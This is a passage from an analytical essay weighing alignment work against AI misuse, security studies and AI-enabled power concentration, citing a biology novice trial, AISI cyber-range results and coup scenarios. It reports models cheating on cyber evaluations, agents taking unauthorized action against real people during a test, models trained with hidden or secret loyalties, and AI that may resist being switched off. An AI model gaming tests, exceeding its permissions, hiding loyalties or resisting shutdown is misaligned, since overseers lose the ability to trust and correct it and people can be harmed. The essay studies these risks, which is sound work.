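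Refusal training is harder to hand over to security specialists. The developer wants the model to refuse, and researchers have to make it refuse and check whether it really does, which is close to the definition of alignment research. A specializer could answer that plenty of people already do this work, and the mix of papers in *Whose Safety?* supports that answer. This is a fair reason for a newcomer to choose something else. But the people doing the work are AI safety researchers, so it isn't evidence that other fields cover this half of misuse.

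### The trial with 153 novices

Neither biologists nor machine-learning researchers could determine alone how much AI helps a beginner with dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

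Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

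The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. The models participants used are also more than a year old, and participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The result is therefore reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 chatbots, but much less so about trained biologists or today's models.

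Specialists and superforecasters were far off in forecasting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. The models' test scores were also misleading. Leading models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some manual skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and that a beginner can't always tell when a model's answer is wrong.

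The researchers needed biologists to choose realistic tasks and judge the samples. Experts in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design and decided whether publication was safe. The researchers also needed knowledge of AI to pick the models and teach people to use them. One of the two senior authors works at METR. Without such a trial, AI evaluators might have kept inferring the danger from test scores, and biologists would have had only their own guesses, which were too high.

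Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how often people succeed, not how many try. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and ten times as many people try because of it, there will be 14 times as many successes. Estimating how many people would try is a job for the police and intelligence services, and machine-learning researchers have no special insight into it.

### The cyber range results

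In cybersecurity, the experts were wrong in the other direction. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of its ranges, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this took five months. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and the table adds Constantin's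 figures for time and cost.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. Its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

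The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. Twelve successes on one network are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but an attacker who fails can pay another $168 and try again.

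Tests on real software and hardware suggest that some targets are still beyond the reach of AI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top "elite" category.

Only experienced security engineers could have built Zero Energy, because a network with accidental security holes would have made the models look more capable than they are. But people who understand models have to run the test and interpret the result. AISI has found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities, so someone has to read the records to check that each success was real. In one routine cyber test, meant to measure what a criminal could do with the model, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized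 action against real people and organizations, and AISI ended up investigating an alignment failure.

Companies can't avoid the problem by not teaching models to hack. AISI thinks hacking abilities increasingly come as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Security specialists will therefore keep facing new capabilities that nobody designed as weapons, and AI companies will decide when those capabilities arrive.

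### Does experience with older technologies carry over?

People have a long history of stopping one another from misusing technology. Governments license explosives, inspect chemical plants, guard uranium and punish murder whatever the weapon. On this view, AI is another dangerous tool, and a civilization that has survived eight decades of nuclear weapons has institutions that can adapt to it. We have no comparable experience with machines that try to take control, which seems a good reason for alignment researchers to concentrate on that risk.

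Some people conclude nearly the opposite, that we should work on misuse first. An AI too weak to take over the world could still help somebody kill many people, so we will face that danger earlier. But unless the misuse were bad enough to end or cripple civilization, we would still face the risk of takeover afterward, and might have had less time to prepare for it.

The more serious objection is that our experience comes from a time when few people had dangerous skills, attackers were slow and defenders had time to adapt. All three could change, though faster in some fields than in others.

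Rare skills protect us because the people who could build a biological weapon mostly have good jobs and no wish to kill anyone, while the people who would like to kill thousands mostly lack the training. An AI that could teach or do the difficult parts would remove this protection. The novice trial suggests that it was still largely intact in laboratory work in 2025. Zero Energy suggests that it is much weaker in hacking, where the AI can do the work itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* makes a similar distinction. It expects hardware to hold back autonomous drones and considers software-based capabilities more urgent, although it counts the AI-assisted design of biological weapons among these. The novice trial tested laboratory work rather than design, so it does not rule out that risk.

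Speed matters because much of policing happens after the crime. Detectives need weeks or months to identify a hacker, and the prospect of arrest deters others. One million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts on networks like Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. No police force could investigate the attempts as fast as a well-funded group could make them. After the test, the NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

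There were 23 years to adapt between the first use of nuclear weapons and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, but seven months between the first AI success on a weakly defended range and GPT-6.2 Astra's success on a hardened one.

A company's safeguards can give defenders some time, but only until somebody releases a similar model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can ban that model's users, who can also remove its safeguards. AISI found that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that gap held, anyone could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. Open models are cheap to use. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports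 that the same test budget on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Developers may be able to make open models safer before release by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI tested this on protein models. The method needs biologists to identify the dangerous data and machine-learning researchers to check what the model can still do without it. The filtering worked and left other abilities mostly intact, but someone may be able to restore the dangerous ability with further training.

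So far, attackers have mostly used AI to do familiar things faster. In September, software makers were issuing record numbers of patches, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and an organization that had followed the standard advice would have been much safer, so what security specialists already know still applies very well in 2026. But Zero Energy's designers followed much of that advice too. If criminals get models that good, the standard advice may stop being enough, at least for organizations without a security team monitoring for attacks.

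Defenders can also use AI. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). However, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon thinks attackers will benefit more for now, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely. For instance, a hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on the network that runs its intensive care unit, but a criminal doesn't care if his agent breaks that network.

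In biology, AI has so far given beginners less help, but defense is much slower. A programmer can fix a software flaw in an afternoon, while the fastest vaccine program in history took most of a year. Protective equipment, clean indoor air and early detection would help against an engineered virus whether or not AI had designed it, so nearly all of this work would still be useful in a world with transformative AI.

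Unfortunately, the efforts that seem most effective against an engineered pandemic probably get less than a tenth of what the world spends on alignment and control. If both problems have equal weight, then under the w/E rule an extra dollar is more than ten times as valuable for those efforts. Premise 1 is therefore much truer of hacking, where companies pay to protect themselves, than of the worst biological attacks. Biosecurity mostly needs more biologists and engineers, so this is a stronger argument for expanding that field than for alignment researchers to move into it.

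### Do security scholars study transformative AI?

Security studies, a branch of international relations, covers how transformative AI would change the balance of power between countries and who would go to war over it. People who patch software rarely need to ask these questions. The field's best-known treatment of the subject comes from RAND, a research organization that has long advised the American military. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) summarized for a Senate subcommittee a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people.

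His first problem is a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. The second is a slower shift in power toward the countries that adopt AI best. He thinks adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. The third is misuse by "nonexperts", with AI as a "malicious mentor" that explains how to make a weapon, though he notes that knowing how to build one isn't the same as building it. The fourth is AI that acts on its own and may resist being switched off. The last is the race to develop AI, in which a country might attack because it wrongly believes a rival is about to win.

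This is clearly about AI far beyond today's, so the complaint that other fields study only current systems doesn't apply to it. It also includes takeover, which counts a little against premise 2. Mitre advised the government to plan for a loss of control, although planning a response to a loss of control is different from working out how to prevent it. Of the five problems, one is about misuse by individuals and three are about rivalry between states. Scholars of war would be expected to emphasize rivalry, and that may be the right emphasis. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which comes to the subject from AI safety, also considers war perhaps the most worrying kind of misuse, because new technologies have so often become destructive through war.

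RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on whether competition between the United States and China could lead to conflict, published as RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). RAND now has a permanent Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which brings together technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists and runs simulated crises. A workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, says governments should prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. By comparison, the NCSC's threat assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, looks ahead only to 2028.

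Some of the work came from AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote the paper on AGI for a collection on AI and national security put together by the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign policy forum. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, he warns that human-level AI is likely if current trends continue. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for a similar study, *AI and International Security*, but they did so as employees of OpenAI.

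Most of these institutions advise governments, and there is less sign of interest among university scholars. The Teaching, Research and International Policy project tries to poll every international relations scholar in the United States. *Snap Poll 23 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) covers the conflict between Iran and Israel, and *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers the Iran war. These polls are designed to follow the news, so they are weak evidence of what scholars research, but they suggest what the profession considers urgent.

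Surveys about AI itself have questioned a broader group. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey of how officials weigh the risk of losing control of advanced AI against the need to deploy it, and calls the survey the first of its kind. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected by 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (Brandt and Segal) reports that the experts disagreed about almost everything but agreed that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming.

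These statements by security specialists show that their field has noticed transformative AI but does not yet have much to offer on it. The field also pays uneven attention to the threats. Security scholars are used to asking what a hostile country or a terrorist might do to their own country, and none of Mitre's five problems is a government, or a faction within one, using AI to seize power at home.

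## Does anyone study extreme concentration of power?

Many people outside AI safety work to keep governments and companies from becoming too powerful. Judges strike down unlawful orders, competition authorities block mergers, journalists expose corruption, and political scientists study why democracies fail. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of Forethought counts all of this as work on moderate concentrations of power. But she knew of only a few dozen people working on the extreme form, in which AI lets a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future, and even fewer working on it full-time. As of September 2025, she knew of one public grant program for this work, worth $4 million.

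In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions: AI helps one actor or a small group gain power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. A president who ignores a court order is alarming but doesn't yet meet this definition.

### How many people and how much money?

Nobody seems to have published a newer head count, and 80,000 Hours had not changed its own by September 2026. Stead and Hobbs, who cite market data from early 2026, also found relatively few organizations working on the problem.

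Funding has grown. The $4 million program appears to be *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, for which the Future of Life Institute reviewed applications in 2024 and later funded 13 projects. The institute expected to give each project $100,000 to $500,000, so the total was probably between $1.3 million and the $4 million limit. Not all of this money went to work on extreme concentration of power. One project tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another seeks safeguards that people can't easily remove from open models, which would help at least as much against misuse as against concentration of power. A third, on how political systems could become permanently locked in, is much closer to what Hadshar means.

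Longview Philanthropy has since run a second public round, its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, 2026. It covered twelve areas, from autonomous weapons to taxation, and typical grants were expected to be $100,000 to $2 million a year. Ten such grants would cost $1 million to $20 million a year. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* also offered newcomers funding and advice until February 2026. Even on the high estimate, the first and second public rounds together come to under 3% of the roughly $1 billion the world spends each year on alignment and control, though some private money is also available.

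The moderate form attracts funding more easily. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a single set of grants for work on AI and democracy, workers' rights, journalism and education. Much of this work could be useful whatever happens, but it has a much broader purpose than preventing a permanent dictatorship.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said the extreme form was so neglected that it could be a hundredth as important as preventing extinction from AI and still be competitive. The head counts don't quite support this. With 1,000 people on alignment and 36 on power concentration, the two are equal under the w/E rule when power concentration has about one twenty-eighth of alignment's weight. A hundredth would be enough if 3,600 people worked on alignment, which is possible if Todd's "thousands" is right.

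### Why do rulers need other people?

Even a dictator needs people to fire on crowds, process arrest warrants and do the work that funds the regime, and each of these people can refuse. The table shows how AI might remove the need for their cooperation.

| Check on a ruler | Whom the ruler needs | What AI could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mutiny or coup | Soldiers and officers | Operate weapons and coordinate units |
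| Refusals and leaks | Officials | Carry out orders and handle the paperwork |
| Strike | Workers | Keep offices, factories and power plants running |
| Tax revolt | Taxpayers | Produce income that the state can tax |

Elections also depend on soldiers and officials, though less directly. A president who loses an election usually leaves because he expects them to stop obeying him. If they were replaced by machines that obeyed him regardless, he could stay in office after losing.

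Longview Philanthropy calls this "coalition substitution". Large projects have always required a coalition. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If an illegal order requires 20 officers, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If loyal AI systems replace 17 of them, the chance that the remaining three all obey is 73%. Real officers influence one another, so the true numbers would differ, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

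The 17 systems might also be copies of one model, so whoever trained it would have decided for all of them. This could benefit the public. If the model refused illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, all 17 would refuse, and the ruler could not threaten or bribe them into obeying. Automation therefore makes a coup easier or harder depending on whose instructions the machines follow.

Existing research may miss this because rulers have always needed people, such as soldiers and taxpayers. Researchers who study why some rulers are more constrained than others therefore have no data on what happens when that need disappears.

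### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

The first is open loyalty, in which a head of state brings AI into the army and the civil service and has it trained to obey him personally instead of the law. He can then cancel the next election, and the systems that run much of the government will help him. Hadshar points out that this doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a company with a big lead. Several competing companies could sell him the systems, as long as none refused or the refusals didn't matter.

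Secret loyalty is harder to notice. The head of an AI company could tell its models to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation would do the same to the one after. If governments bought these models, he might eventually control an army he had no legal authority over. Technical audits are the obvious defense. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these objectives are simple and easy to detect.

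The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or persuade opponents to give in. 80,000 Hours also considers hacking, in which a group with much better AI takes over or disables many military systems at once. This has become easier to imagine since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened company network for $168, although an army would have people defending its network.

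All of these depend on how much authority governments give to machines. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. An army that could hold a capital without human soldiers would need much more than one such weapon. Seizing one country is also only a step toward controlling the world, unless the country is the United States or China and has a lead in AI. Hadshar suspects that a coup might come at the end of a long, messy process, and that our plans for protecting today's governments could be irrelevant by then.

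A country might also gain control by outgrowing everyone else. No country now produces more than a quarter of world GDP. If a country with that share grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would produce 99% of world output in about 25 years. But it would have to keep its technology from spreading throughout and give up much of the benefit of trade, so this seems less likely than it would from the growth rates alone.

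### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. We rarely notice how much this dependence on people matters because we have never seen a society without it.

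They give the example of a cup of coffee, which farmers, drivers and baristas supply because customers can pay for it. Customers can pay mostly because they have jobs. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP. If AI does the work, the money no longer goes to workers by default, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

This outcome can happen without any company wanting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to a faster firm that doesn't. Students and employers stop investing in skills that AI is expected to acquire, which makes people easier to replace. Companies that profit from automation then spend some of the money influencing politicians and public opinion, so the state becomes less likely to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these effects reinforce one another,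 and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping them.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be rich but have little say in what the economy is for. This fits Restrepo's model, in which wages hold up while labor's share of income approaches zero. In the absolute case, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

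Relative disempowerment is easy to overlook because everyone might feel better off. Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate. A general strike today directly threatens the 60% of its tax base that comes from wages. It soon threatens most of the rest too, because companies can't operate without staff. If labor's share were 1% and machines did the essential work, the government could ignore a strike indefinitely. It might still treat people generously, but they couldn't force it to.

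Gradual disempowerment could leave either AI systems or a few humans in control. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people who study it consider the distinction arbitrary, and she partly agrees. She limits her subject to human rulers mainly to keep it manageable. The count of a few dozen people therefore depends on definitions, since researchers could work on the same mechanisms without calling their subject power concentration.

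### What can the older fields contribute?

Political scientists know a lot about coups. Erica De Bruin describes a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. Naunihal Singh explains such cases by treating a coup as a coordination game. Most officers want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters only have to convince everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

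That explanation depends on human officers, who can change their minds during a coup. An army of machines would follow its training and its commanders' orders, and a rumor that the president had fled might make no difference. But the people trying to stop a coup would still need to find out quickly what was happening and trust one another to act, so Singh's work is useful for protecting them whether the soldiers are humans or machines.

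Rulers have often guarded against coups by keeping separate forces that can fight each other. This could work with AI-run forces too, provided that they are independent. If the same company trained the AI for all of them, a single hidden loyalty would be enough to bring them under common control, even if the government had carefully separated their commanders.

Research on democratic decline also applies only in part. 80,000 Hours, citing a 2021 overview by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, says that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. It adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. These statistics come entirely from countries whose rulers needed people, so they are weak evidence about a country whose rulers don't. Studies of how opponents have recognized and resisted the usual method of decline should still be useful, because an elected leader can weaken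 the courts, the press and the civil service one step at a time without replacing any workers with AI.

The closest precedent may be the "resource curse". A state that lives on oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Longview Philanthropy invites research on whether income from AI could have the same effect. The older research is directly relevant because it studies rulers who need their people less. Oil states still need soldiers and officials, however, so AI could make the problem much worse if it replaced them. Norway is somewhat reassuring because it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its people still do nearly all the work.

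Antitrust economists study a different kind of power, a company's ability to charge more than it could if it had competitors. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton apply this idea to AI in a chapter of the NBER volume on transformative AI. A hypothetical example shows why this power matters for workers. Suppose AI can do a $100 job at a cost of $10. If suppliers compete, the price falls toward $10 and customers save nearly $90, which they can spend on other things. A monopolist might charge $95. The worker loses his job either way, but under the monopoly customers save only $5 and the supplier makes $85.

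This reasoning doesn't depend on anyone cooperating with a ruler, and neither do the standard measures of concentration. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when this sum is above 1,800, and Nvidia's share alone contributes 83², or 6,889.

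The remedies rely on people more than the measurements do. High prices attract rivals partly because employees can leave and start a company, which a company's own AI can't do. A court-ordered breakup works only if the company still has to obey the court. Competition among suppliers wouldn't stop a head of state from buying loyal AI systems from several of them. Governments may also want a dominant company for military reasons. A Future of Life Institute grant funds a framework for when American agencies should consider national security in antitrust cases involving AI, which is a good example of applying an established field to a new part of the problem.

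Constitutional lawyers have thought longest about how to divide power, but most constitutions were written on the assumption that people would carry out the decisions. A court has no soldiers of its own, so when it rules against a president, it relies on officials to obey the ruling instead of him. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president can't keep a standing army without returning to Congress for money. Unpaid soldiers eventually go home, but a force of machines that already had electricity and spare parts could keep working after the money ran out. Two years is also a long time at the pace of progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

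The principle of dividing authority doesn't depend on human labor. A rule that two branches of government must approve a military operation could bind AI at least as well as it binds people, if engineers built it into the systems. Lawyers would then have to define the rule exactly. Longview Philanthropy asks, for instance, whether an AI should refuse an order that looks valid but that it expects a court to overturn. It also wants research on how government AI could report illegal requests, and on treating the logs of AI agents as official records that agencies must keep. Lawyers have long dealt with similar questions about soldiers, whistleblowers and archives.

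Longview says that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities, and it wants those communities to take rapid AI progress seriously. The NBER did something similar when it asked economists to assume transformative AI. Researchers' skills seem to carry over better than their findings. These fields are so large that if even one or two percent of their work carries over, it could outweigh what a few dozen specialists produce. But the useful share is smallest for the most important checks, which work because people can refuse. Hadshar doesn't expect people who work on antitrust or inequality to start working on checks designed for AI unless someone prompts them.

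### Will existing institutions defend themselves?

Power may stay distributed without any deliberate effort. AI might improve less than expected, or several companies might have similarly capable AI, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. Open models have recently been only months behind the best closed ones in hacking, which somewhat supports this view. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on him.

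Most people with power today, including most executives, generals and members of parliament, would lose it in the extreme scenario, so they have good reason to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Voters and unions could react to AI long before it has replaced them.

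This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as the default outcome, but a less persuasive reason not to worry. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural means of resisting. Historically, much of the opposition also came from people who could withhold their labor or refuse to fight. Opposition would be most effective early, while people still have jobs to walk out of, but the danger is hardest to see then. Jedlička himself doesn't predict a peaceful correction. He thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the technology.

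Hadshar also argues that powerful people often fail to defend their own interests. They are divided on AI safety, for example, even though extinction would be bad for them too. A war or unemployment may distract them, and secrecy could make it hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power. Some could be bought off, since anyone with capital might become enormously rich. She accepts that institutions could respond in time if change continued at today's speed, but she doesn't expect it to. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will transform the economy and how visible the danger will be.

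The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", has already tested how institutions respond. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), it began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Institutions did respond, as Jedlička would expect,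 but they disagreed about whether to restrain the company or the government.

### Could attention to the subject backfire?

That disagreement makes it harder to help, because a measure that restrains one actor can strengthen another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. Even removing secret loyalties can have a downside. In one of Hadshar's examples, a well-meaning company has hidden a way to switch off its systems if a government uses them for a coup, and an audit would remove this protection too. Few people would want to rely on companies' good intentions, but the example shows how hard it is to know whether a safeguard lowers the total risk.

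Publishing research can also do harm. A detailed account of how to carry out a coup with AI might help someone attempt one. If everyone believes that their rivals are about to seize power, they may try to do it first. And if one political party adopts the issue, the other may oppose sensible precautions that nearly everybody would otherwise support. Hadshar, who told 80,000 Hours that "boring is good", originally wrote her profile about AI-enabled coups and changed the subject to power concentration partly because it sounded less provocative.

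These risks are greatest for detailed scenarios and smallest for defenses that a plotter can't easily use, such as transparency about which AI systems exist and who has access to them. Hadshar also favors tools that help people check facts and work out what is happening, because these would help against several routes to concentrated power, though plotters could also use some of them to coordinate.

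80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. For now, though, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because the field is too new to offer many projects or jobs and badly executed work could backfire. It says that working on the problem is probably the best option for people who are well placed to contribute. It especially wants people in AI companies and AI governance to keep the risk in mind, since their ordinary decisions can shift power without their noticing.

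The w/E rule can't capture this advice because it always gives a newcomer a positive value, even though a careless newcomer to a field of 36 people could make the problem worse.

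## Can alignment be worked on separately from the other risks?

The case for specializing depends on whether alignment researchers can do their part without the people who work on the other risks. A plumber and a roofer can repair the same house without knowing each other's plans, but a surgeon and an anesthetist have to work together, even though neither could do the other's job. If alignment is more like surgery, a specialist still needs to know a fair amount about misuse and political power.

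### Can the other risks wait for aligned AI?

One reason to put alignment first is that whether the other problems matter may depend on it, a view MacAskill and Moorhouse call "all or nothing" and reject. If a misaligned superintelligence takes over, it will make no difference whether we had a fair tax system or a well-designed constitution. If the superintelligence is aligned, it could help us stop engineered viruses, support people who lose their jobs and restrain would-be dictators, probably much better than we could alone. On this view, work on those problems now would be either wasted or unnecessary.

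The strength of this view depends mostly on how much we expect aligned AI to help with the other risks. If the chance of takeover is 20%, the other risks still matter in 80% of cases, so they lose only a fifth of their weight. If aligned AI would then solve 90% of what remains, they keep just 8% of their original weight. Even then, alignment may not come out ahead. If another risk started with the same weight as alignment and has 50 people working on it, compared with 1,000 on alignment, the w/E rule implies that a newcomer would still do 1.6 times as much good working on that risk, although the rule is unreliable for a field of 50. The 90% is also an average. Aligned AI might solve some problems completely, but people will have settled others, for better or worse, before it exists, and a newcomer can choose to work on those.

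MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today helps patients only until the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology or technology that can reshape people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in both areas.

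They think a human power grab is different because it could happen before anyone has a superintelligence to ask for help. An AI can take over a country more easily with willing help from people who already have money, authority or soldiers, so people could seize power with AI that couldn't yet do so by itself. If they succeeded, they would control the superintelligence that came later, and their opponents couldn't use it to remove them. This argument depends on a reasonable interval between AI that can help with a power grab and superintelligence. If AI went from a useful assistant to a superintelligence in a few weeks, most plotters would be too slow to take advantage.

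For other problems, the chance to influence the outcome comes well before the problem itself. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so whoever is in charge shortly before superintelligence arrives may well decide how to use it.

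Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose China has a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence, the United States has the other 80%, and the winner will control everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. This holds if each additional share is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the share, for example, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 0.45 to China, and the gamble is worth 0.2. The United States would gain too, because a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and its gamble is worth 0.8. Once either country has won, it no longer has a reason to share.

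The winner might still break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such commitments credible. They suggest that AI could help, for example if two countries could verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty. But the countries could verify this only if somebody knew how to tell what an AI system will do, which is an alignment problem. So the parties may need to negotiate the agreement before superintelligence arrives, and it may not work until part of alignment is solved.

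Aligned AI also can't help people who have no access to it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments need time to change procurement rules and get secure systems, and a delay of a few months could be very damaging during a period of rapid change. Machine-learning researchers may have to act early too. They can influence AI companies by refusing to work for those that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their research.

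Labor displacement looks like the easiest of the three risks to postpone. A government with an aligned superintelligence could probably design better taxes and benefits than we can now, and it could replace a bad benefit system later. But it would have to want to help people who could no longer strike, so keeping governments answerable to their citizens is urgent even if the details of welfare policy aren't. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want defenses against engineered viruses as soon as possible, because someone may release a virus before AI can stop it.

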